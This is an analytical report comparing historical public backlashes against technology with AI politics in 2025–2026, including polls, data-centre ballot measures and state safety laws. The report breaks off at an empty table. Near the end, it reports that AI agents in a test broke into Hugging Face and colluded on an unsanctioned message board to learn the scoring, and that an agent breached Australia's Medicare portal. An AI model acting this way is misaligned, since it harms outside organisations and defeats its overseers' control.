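Experiments can measure how a few minutes of anger change people's answers, but we need history to learn what governments do after months or years of public hostility. West's hopeful forecast drew on the examples of cars, television and the internet, but a pessimist could just as easily point to nuclear power. It is fairer to ask the same questions about several cases: what the grievance was, whom people blamed, how they felt, what they demanded and what law followed.

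The question about feelings is the hardest to answer. For the older cases, historians have to infer emotions from letters, speeches and behaviour, and they already know what happened afterwards. If we call a crowd angry because it smashed machines, we can't use its anger to explain the smashing.

### The Luddites and the Frame-Breaking Act

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on frames that most of them rented. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes how pay per piece was falling and speculators had bought frames to rent out, which brought more workers into the trade. Some employers were also using wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from flat cloth. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute, but they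 objected to these poorly made stockings, which they thought would ruin the trade.

The Luddites' attacks were more selective than the modern meaning of "Luddite" suggests. Early in 1811, knitters removed a part from the knitting frames they objected to, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. They began smashing frames after employers refused to compromise. In November, defenders of one employer's house shot an attacker dead. The others forced their way in and broke the furniture and every wide frame, but left the standard frames alone.

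The Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812* reproduces a declaration that threatened to destroy frames whose owners made shoddy goods, paid less than the agreed prices or paid wages in anything but coin. These demands are closer to labour regulation than to a ban on machinery.

The Luddites' writing sounds furious. One poster accused an employer of making £15,000 while reducing 700 workers to poverty, and blamed his "most diabolical motives". The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* shows a note that threatened informers with death. Both texts fit the theory that angry people blame someone. But Randall notes that threatening letters were a normal stage in industrial bargaining, because they let workers state demands without anyone identifying himself as the negotiator. A 15-year-old wrote one letter that threatened to burn factories and shoot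 farmers. The knitters also wrote politely to employers, asking for advice on a petition to Parliament.

Bargaining worked for a while. Employers agreed to restore the old prices in March 1811 and improved the offer in November, but no one could make every employer keep to the agreements, and the attacks resumed each time some of them ignored the terms.

Parliament responded to the frame-breaking with the death penalty. Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the official report of the 14 February 1812 debate, records that the rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames and that the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham in under a month. The Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, described "a system bordering almost on insurrection". He thought fear of death would stop a man from "gratifying his feelings of hatred or resentment" when fear of transportation to a penal colony had not. *The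 Frame Breaking Act*, dated 20 March 1812, made breaking a stocking or lace frame a capital crime until March 1814.

The Earl of Carlisle predicted in the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that people would stop informing on frame-breakers if the penalty was death. Nottingham's town clerk had already heard the same from his informers. Randall thinks the Act did as little to help prosecutions as the law before it, but that the threat of hanging, together with extra troops, changed the atmosphere in the region. It is hard to tell how much the Act contributed, since Ryder had told the Commons that the disturbances had stopped more than a week before he proposed it.

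The knitters then formed a committee, collected signatures and lobbied for a bill that would set minimum pay and ban the inferior stockings. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reproduces the debate of 24 July 1812, in which the Lords rejected the bill in one afternoon after more than five months of lobbying. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that employers would dismiss workers in slack periods if they had to pay them a minimum, and that the cheap stockings were in great demand. The Earl of Liverpool, who had defended terror as a deterrent in March, now said that commerce did best when legislators left it alone. Lord Holland, who had tried to narrow the death penalty, also opposed the bill, so sympathy for desperate workers was evidently not enough to make a politician support the remedy they wanted.

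In 1812, the government protected the machines and punished the people who attacked them, and the workers' alternative failed. This doesn't fit any of the three outcomes that forecasters expect for AI.

### The Swing riots and the vote

Farm labourers rioted on a much larger scale in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. The rioters signed threatening letters with the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. They burned haystacks, demanded money and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of the year.

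Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had them. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without. But this comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble.

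The researchers therefore looked at soil. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Soil type should have affected riots mainly through the machines, and parishes with heavy and light soil had seen similar unrest before 1830. Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a parish with nothing else had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. The estimated effect of one machine is then

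0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

An estimate of 6.4 riots per threshing machine is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The advertisements used to count machines probably missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes (11%) had advertisements that mentioned one. If the advertisements recorded 11% of machines on every kind of soil, the true figure would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine (6.4 × 0.11), which is still a large effect.

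The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive. If it is right, the political response to AI may depend on both how many people lose their jobs and whether they can find other work.

The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government later commuted. The riots may still have slowed the adoption of new technology. Caprettini and Voth's 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that areas with riots adopted less new technology and produced fewer patents for decades, though this is not among the main findings of the published article.

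Political reform followed, but it mostly benefited people other than the rioters. At most 3% of the English population could vote, and the general election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote and give seats to the growing industrial cities. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 constituencies. The average share of seats held by pro-reform politicians rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Nearby riots account for about half of that rise in the paper's simplest estimates, and for all of it in estimates from its other methods. As expected, the riots didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

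Aidt and Franck think that voters who had seen the violence feared a revolution and hoped that limited reform would prevent one. The prime minister, Charles Grey, made the same argument when he spoke of "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

In a later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, the same economists found less evidence that fear mattered. They studied how members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831, when it passed by 302 votes to 301. Riots in towns had some influence on these votes, but riots in the countryside had no clear influence. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and politicians also voted for their own advantage. Both papers could be right, because the voters lived near the burning haystacks, while most members of Parliament had a home in London and did not live in the places they represented.

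The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate but gave the farm labourers no vote. Two years later the new Parliament reformed poor relief, which Aidt and Franck list among the policies that favoured the existing elite. The labourers were probably angry, but only the property owners' fear shaped the law. A forecaster who knew how most English people felt in 1830 could have predicted little about what Parliament would do.

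### *The Jungle* and the food laws of 1906

Upton Sinclair wrote his 1906 novel *The Jungle* to make Americans care about workers, but it led to a law about meat. The novel follows an immigrant family in Chicago's meatpacking district, where workers had just lost a strike. Wade (1991), in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, reports that Sinclair wanted to frighten the country with what employers were doing to their workers, and that he paid little attention to the meat while he was in Chicago. Readers ignored his socialism and remembered the rats that went into the hoppers and the workers who fell into vats and became lard. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center quotes Sinclair as saying that he had aimed at the public's heart and "by accident I hit it in the stomach".

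The main emotion seems to have been disgust, which a debate about anger and anxiety can easily leave out. Disgusted readers could stop buying meat without waiting for Congress to act. The history writer Christopher Klein reports that meat sales fell, Germany and France banned American meat, and Britain stopped importing American canned meat. President Theodore Roosevelt published a summary of his investigators' findings and threatened to release the rest. By then the meatpackers were losing contracts, and they agreed to more inspection.

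The Meat Inspection Act strengthened a system that already existed. Congress had authorised federal meat inspection in 1890–91, when European countries were refusing American pork, and by 1900 inspectors worked in 149 packinghouses. The Food and Drugs Act, which Roosevelt signed on the same day, followed nearly 100 food and drug bills in Congress since 1879, by the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) count. The FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement* calls the meat-industry conditions Sinclair described the "final precipitating force" behind both laws. According to a historian's account published by the FDA, Roosevelt came late to the cause, but his support was decisive.

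The public didn't need accurate information to help bring about a law. Sinclair told an interviewer that he had visited the plants only three times, and Roosevelt privately called three-quarters of what Sinclair said false. The president's investigators didn't confirm everything in the novel, but they found enough wrong at the plants to justify a law. People alarmed by exaggerated stories about AI might similarly push a legislature to pass a good law, if someone checks the facts before writing it.

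### The automation debate of the 1960s

In the early 1960s, many Americans worried that computers and automatic machinery would leave them without work. Unemployment averaged 6.7% in 1961, and President Kennedy said that keeping full employment while machines replaced workers was a major challenge of the decade. Most people had no particular company to blame. In 1964 a group of activists and academics sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which argued that the economy would soon need so little human labour that the government should guarantee everyone an income.

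Congress responded by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, with members from business, unions and universities. By the time the commission reported in 1966, unemployment had fallen to about 4%. The commission concluded that technology was destroying particular jobs but not work in general. It still proposed that the government employ people who could not find work, starting with 500,000 jobs, and asked Congress to consider a minimum income. Congress adopted neither. In 1969, President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families, which the House of Representatives passed but the Senate did not.

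West Coast dockworkers did better. In 1960 their union agreed to let employers mechanise the ports, and the employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years for guaranteed earnings and early retirement. The union could shut the ports, while most people who worried about computers had nothing comparable to bargain with. The dockworkers were also responding to machines that already existed, whereas the national proposals rested largely on a forecast of mass unemployment and lost their urgency when it did not come true.

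### Genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The best example of alarm leading to careful oversight comes from one city. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some researchers, worried about the risks, called for a pause on certain experiments in 1974 and agreed on precautions the next year. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines.

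Harvard University was then planning a laboratory in Cambridge for experiments that required fairly strict containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared that an organism might escape and cause an incurable disease. He had also fought with Harvard for years, so some of his hostility had little to do with DNA. A few Harvard scientists opposed the laboratory too, which made it harder to dismiss the critics as ignorant.

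In July the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and later extended the halt. The city appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. In February the council made the recommendations law and banned the most dangerous class of experiments from the city.

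The halt was strict, but it gave the board time to answer a question, and the city lifted it once the board had answered. Cambridge also had advantages that a national government regulating AI would lack. It had a detailed set of rules to start from, and it had to deal with only a few laboratories, which had strong reasons to cooperate with the city they worked in. No one yet depended on selling a product that the rules might forbid.

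### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Very little radiation escaped, but officials and the plant's owner gave conflicting accounts. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area.

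President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress. Researchers had questioned local people within months, so the evidence of fear is much better than it is for the Luddites.

The Kemeny Commission blamed people and institutions more than equipment. It criticised the plant's owner for poor training and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for neglecting human error. Afterwards, operators received better training, the regulator required better emergency planning, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. The Kemeny Commission also discussed a halt to new construction but could not agree on one.

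Many other people wanted to end nuclear power altogether, and about 200,000 attended a rally in New York that September. But the American nuclear industry was already in trouble before the accident, so public fear and anger alone do not explain its decline. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and reactors were becoming more expensive. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

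The new safety rules also gave opponents a way to stop nuclear plants. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that no plan could evacuate Long Island in time, and it refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant. The plant's owner completed the reactor but never ran it commercially. Whether the county's refusal was careful oversight or obstruction depends mainly on whether it was right about the evacuation. Similar arguments now arise when local councils refuse permits for data centres.

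### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe had required official approval to release any genetically modified (GM) organism since 1990, before American GM soya began to arrive in 1996. But in March 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Many Europeans then had little reason to believe officials who said GM food was safe.

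People who opposed genetically modified (GM) crops could blame Monsanto, the American company behind the best-known GM seeds. They also had little to lose by refusing the crops, because the first ones mainly helped farmers control weeds and pests. Surveys at the time mostly measured perceived risk, trust and support, so they don't show how much of the opposition came from fear and how much from anger.

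Activists destroyed test fields, and supermarkets removed genetically modified (GM) ingredients from their own brands. After October 1998, the European Union (EU) approved no new GM products for more than five years. In June 1999, five EU governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU created a food safety agency in 2002, passed the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and approved a GM maize for food in May 2004.

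The freeze formally led to careful oversight, but European farmers still grow very few GM crops, and since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban their cultivation for reasons other than safety. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay. Defenders can reply that consumers had a right to know what they were eating, and that labels gave them a choice they had lacked. But labels don't make food safer, so the rules satisfied a demand for control as much as for safety.

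### Whether emotion explains the results

The table compares the likely feelings in each case with four other things that might explain the outcome.

| Case | Likely feelings | Clear culprit? | Existing regulator? | Remedy ready? | Organised interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-breaking | Anger among workers, then fear among voters | Yes | No | Yes, for the knitters | Employers and landowners dominated Parliament | Repression, then votes for other people |
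| *The Jungle* | Disgust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Packers needed to win back customers | Food safety laws |
| Automation | Worry | No | No | Only in outline | Unions were strong in some industries | Most proposals lapsed |
| Cambridge | Fear, some anger at Harvard | Partly | Yes | Yes | Universities needed the city's consent | Temporary halt, then rules |
| Three Mile Island | Fear, some anger | Yes | Yes | Partly | Utilities wanted to keep their reactors running | Safety reforms and local obstruction |
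| GM crops | Fear, anger and distrust | Yes | Yes, but distrusted | Not at first | Activists and supermarkets opposed seed companies | Freeze, then strict rules |

Emotion poorly predicts the results of a backlash. Fear seems to have been strong in Cambridge, at Three Mile Island and in Europe, but the results were a short halt in Cambridge, a mixture of reform and obstruction after Three Mile Island, and a freeze of more than five years in Europe. Worry about automation led to little more than a commission.

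Whether a regulator already existed is a better predictor of new safety rules. Governments made them in all four cases that had one and in neither of the two that didn't. But in those four cases people feared physical harm, while the knitters and the workers of the 1960s feared for their livelihoods. Governments may be more willing to make food or reactors safer than to protect jobs, whether or not a regulator exists. If so, fear of dangerous AI is more likely to lead to new rules than fear of unemployment.

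A specific remedy seems to help, but only if powerful people will accept it. Congress and Cambridge could act within months because others had already written most of the rules, and the European freeze lasted until the EU had written its own rules. The knitters lost even though they had a complete bill and could name the employers they blamed.

The industry's attitude may matter more. Meatpackers, universities and nuclear utilities all needed other people's confidence to continue their work, so they had a reason to accept rules that might restore it. The stocking merchants' customers wanted cheap goods and did not ask how they were made. An AI company that sells mainly to employers may be more like the merchants than the meatpackers.

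Six cases are too few to choose between these explanations. Suppose that none of the five had anything to do with the results, and that each matched each case purely by the toss of a coin. The chance that a particular explanation would match at least five of the six cases is 7/64, or about 11%. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is

1 − (57/64)⁵ ≈ 44%.

The cases are also famous because something dramatic happened. When shops began to install barcode scanners in the 1970s, American consumer groups and unions objected, and in 1976 Michigan passed a law requiring shops to keep a price on each item. Few people now remember this as a backlash against technology. A fair sample would include many disputes like it, and the fears that faded before anyone proposed a law. Careful oversight and blunt bans would probably both look rarer in that sample.

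Comparing two grievances within one case avoids some of these problems, because the country, the companies and the year stay the same. *The Jungle* accused the meatpackers of mistreating their workers and of selling filthy meat. Readers could blame the same companies for both. But federal inspectors were already checking meat, bills on it were before Congress, and foreign buyers were cancelling orders, while the workers' treatment had no equivalent. Within five months of the book's publication, Congress passed two laws on food and drugs, neither of which raised the workers' wages.

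## Which feelings have reached elections and laws since 2025

A feeling about AI changes a law only after several steps. Enough voters have to care about the issue for politicians to notice, a condition political scientists call salience. Some of those voters then have to act, for example by voting or going to a council meeting, and somebody has to organise them. Finally, a politician has to choose a remedy. The English knitters of 1812 completed every step but the last, because Parliament rejected their bill.

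### Who acts on a feeling

Anger seems to motivate people to take part in politics more than anxiety does. In *Election Night's Alright for Fighting* (2011), Nicholas Valentino, Ted Brader and colleagues compared anger, anxiety and enthusiasm using a randomised experiment, a survey of the 2008 American electorate and pooled election surveys from 1980 to 2004. In all three, anger stood out as the emotion that mobilised people.

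This would give angry people influence out of proportion to their numbers. Suppose a town has 3,000 people who are mainly worried about AI and 1,000 who are mainly angry. If 4% of the worried people and 12% of the angry ones went to a council meeting, there would be 120 of each in the room, and the councillors would think the town was evenly split. The same pattern may explain why the workers in Golin and Rauh's study became more inclined to skip an election after bad news about automation, since nobody had given them a person to blame. But Valentino and Brader's data concern elections, and nobody has shown that anger about AI has the same effect.

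Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about human extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They say this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They would rather campaigners talk about harms that people can picture in their own lives, and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules on AI.

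To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score is then

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and all three messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

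Every answer adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores average around zero and some theme must come out negative even if people find all of them moving. The result therefore shows that extinction is a weaker message than jobs, but not that it puts people off. The survey also didn't require anyone to act, and in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one.

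Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, also report that people in focus groups cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat from AI to politics. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This finding weakens the case for talking about jobs.

By October 2026, people may have found AI's dangers easier to picture. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose its effect on safety and security, 35% its effect on the economy, and 35% its effect on society. But the safety answer covered scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity, so the result may be weak evidence of how many people fear extinction.

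### How much voters care about AI

In late 2025, some Democrats wanted their party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI". They thought voters were alarmed about data centres, energy costs and jobs, and that the Trump administration was too close to the technology industry to respond. Eric Levitz disputed this in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025). Polls show that people dislike AI, but it may not decide elections, because people dislike many things they never vote on.

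The polls at the time supported the sceptics. In December 2025, only 7% of Americans polled by Navigator Research put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about level with crime and taxes. No other issue's share grew as much that year, but AI was still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

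The increase was four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two. During those two months, candidates were campaigning against data centres and AI companies were disclosing that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Navigator's figures can't show which mattered more.

After the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, commentators argued over whether AI had influenced votes. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several voter surveys. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) adds an NBC News poll from October, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a result from the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

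| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centres a factor in your vote? | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence you? | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Did they influence you at all? | 33% yes |
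| TrueDot, whole sample | Which issue mattered most to your vote? | 3% data centres |
| NBC poll, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

The two TrueDot questions about influence went to random halves of the same sample of 1,952 registered voters, so the 24-point gap comes from the wording. People who are asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered somewhat, but many will say it didn't matter if the pollster first offers that answer. The 56% in NBC's exit poll is probably too high for the same reason. Government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) scored far higher on NBC's question. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would presumably have welcomed a low figure, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two halves.

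A small percentage can still matter. Reason points out that nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024. Politicians who know that AI decided only 1% of votes might also still regulate it if they see that voters want them to. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, found that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres as well as on health insurers and drug companies.

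### The votes on data centres

On the same day, some towns and counties voted directly on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, 40 of which the industry's opponents won. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. Lundry, who ran a live tracker, counted 46 industry defeats in 47 measures. His breakdown shows that voters were more willing to reject a data centre than to approve a procedure for evaluating one.

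| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

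Of these, the procedural rules come closest to careful oversight, and the industry's only victory came in a vote on one of them. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected rules requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The result doesn't prove that voters dislike oversight, because the rules also applied to other developments and some voters may not have realised that they covered data centres.

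Organisation mattered a great deal in these places. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that backed restrictions in ten cities and villages and won in all of them. A few dozen people could decide some contests. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents needed zoning rules to get any say over a planned data centre, and the rules passed with 53% of 627 votes, a margin of roughly 40.

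The 47 measures together drew about 260,000 votes, while more than 100 million Americans voted in each of the two previous midterms. Voters in places where opponents had already organised may also be unusually hostile to data centres. But the national exit polls found similar opposition. Lundry reports that 76% of voters in both the NBC and CBS polls opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

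### AI, electricity bills or water

Most of the evidence suggests that these voters objected to data centres more than to AI. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the electricity grid (15%) and water use (13%). This result should be treated with caution because OpenAI, which funded the survey, would rather people worried about bills than about AI. But university researchers got a similar result in an August 2026 survey that let people answer in their own words. In that survey, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as noise.

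Many people who want AI development to continue don't want a data centre near them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) describes a CNBC poll in which about 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. So at least 26% (55 − 29) wanted AI development to continue without supporting a data centre nearby. Annenberg found much the same among heavy AI users.

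Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026) compared voters' views of data centres with different purposes. The share who thought data centres for AI were bad was 37 points larger than the share who thought they were good. For data centres that run services such as cloud storage, the gap was 39 points. AI therefore seems to add nothing to voters' dislike of data centres.

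Energy bills don't fully explain the opposition to data centres either. In the same poll, only 11% chose banning data centres when asked what would lower their own energy bills. Voters also liked the idea of building heavy industry, such as steel mills and smelters, by a margin of 21 points, although smelters use a great deal of electricity. The question asked whether such building was good overall, so the result doesn't fully support Searchlight Institute's conclusion that people aren't simply objecting to anything large near their homes. People who like steel mills in general might still fight one next door.

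But a steel mill employs people, whereas participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether technology companies would use them for surveillance. When someone explained that data centres run Netflix and satellite navigation, a few replied that those already worked fine. These people thought others would benefit while they lived with the drawbacks, a feeling close to the resentment behind demands for redistribution.

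Voters may also have been angry at local officials. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning in November. They may have wanted to punish the council, or just to stop another developer from using the land. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves.

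The polls of these voters asked mainly about opposition and importance rather than emotion, so the evidence about their feelings comes from people who talked to them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, told a Newsweek event that voters were "mad that they felt like the world was spinning faster" and out of their control, rather than angry about one specific thing AI was doing. Appraisal theories associate a lack of control with anxiety, so "mad" may cover both anger and anxiety here. Mamo described young union members in Michigan as stressed and afraid about careers they had just begun.

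### Whether the anger elected anyone

Candidates who opposed data centres did well in the November 2026 midterms. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about five points.

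These candidates might have won anyway, since Democrats did well almost everywhere. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but we would expect this even if the issue changed nobody's vote. If 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed data centres, and an electorate split equally between the parties voted entirely along party lines, Democrats would get 58% of the opponents' votes (87 ÷ 149).

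Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Mamo observed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres before the election. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. If both parties move in the same direction, public anger can change policy without deciding any race.

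The industry had tried to prevent this through political spending. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. Ruddock judges that its spending achieved little.

### Who wrote the safety laws

The American laws that come closest to careful oversight passed before most voters cared about AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

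State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how California should regulate AI models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener added these ideas to SB 53. Small advocacy groups such as Encode worked to pass the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

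State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with them to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Public opinion may have helped, because legislators knew that voters would not punish them for regulating AI. But no campaign like the later one against data centres pushed either bill through. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests decide the outcome, and they expected this to favour the industry. In California and New York, low public attention led to modest safety laws instead. A few legislators were determined to pass a bill, experts had already described a remedy, and at least one leading company could accept it.

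### The fight over state laws

In Washington, the main argument has been about whether states may pass such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a shorter ban, then withdrew her support because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

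Supporters of federal pre-emption, which means overriding state laws, tried again that autumn to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states. The order also directed officials to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt state rules. That proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centres, but the order included no such exemption for laws like SB 53.

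The order's exemptions match the subjects people mobilise about. Children were among the strongest themes in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and data centres were the target of the ballot measures. This is a problem for their strategy of using concrete harms to win broader rules, because politicians can satisfy parents and residents while leaving catastrophic risk unregulated. But Trump's advisers may have chosen these exemptions only because they thought states have a stronger legal claim to regulate buildings and protect children.

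The midterms have reopened the question of who should regulate AI. In Talking Points Memo, the university researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on the agenda in Congress, which they will control. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey predicts a flood of subpoenas for technology executives. Hearings could uncover faults that a safety law should address, or they could mainly give members of Congress a chance to express anger at billionaires. Nick Penniman, founder of the reform group Issue One, wants product-liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them.

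### Two incidents and who took the blame

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

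At first, this was the kind of event that appraisal theories connect with anxiety. The agents had behaved in ways their makers didn't intend, and OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considered the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit therefore presents the attack as OpenAI's fault and as something the company could have prevented, which are the conditions for anger.

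However, the state would probably have made this argument even if nobody was angry, because a court is much more likely to hold a company responsible for harm it could have foreseen. The lawsuit also fits the definition of careful oversight better than that of backlash, if the court examines which safeguards failed and any penalty gives OpenAI a reason to improve them. A penalty that ignored the safeguards would be closer to simple punishment.

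Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A small harm can evidently produce a strong political reaction, especially when those responsible seem to have kept quiet about it.

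A rule that made companies report such breaches promptly would address the delay. Even in California, SB 53 might not require such a report. A loss of control over a model generally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. A breach with minor effects could fall outside the law and still infuriate a government. Australian ministers could respond to this incident by writing a better-targeted rule than California's, or they could use the incident to justify restrictions that have little to do with reporting.

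### How the three forecasts compare with the record

The main events since 2025 don't fit neatly into one forecast.

| Event | Closest outcome | Part played by public feeling |
|---|---|---|
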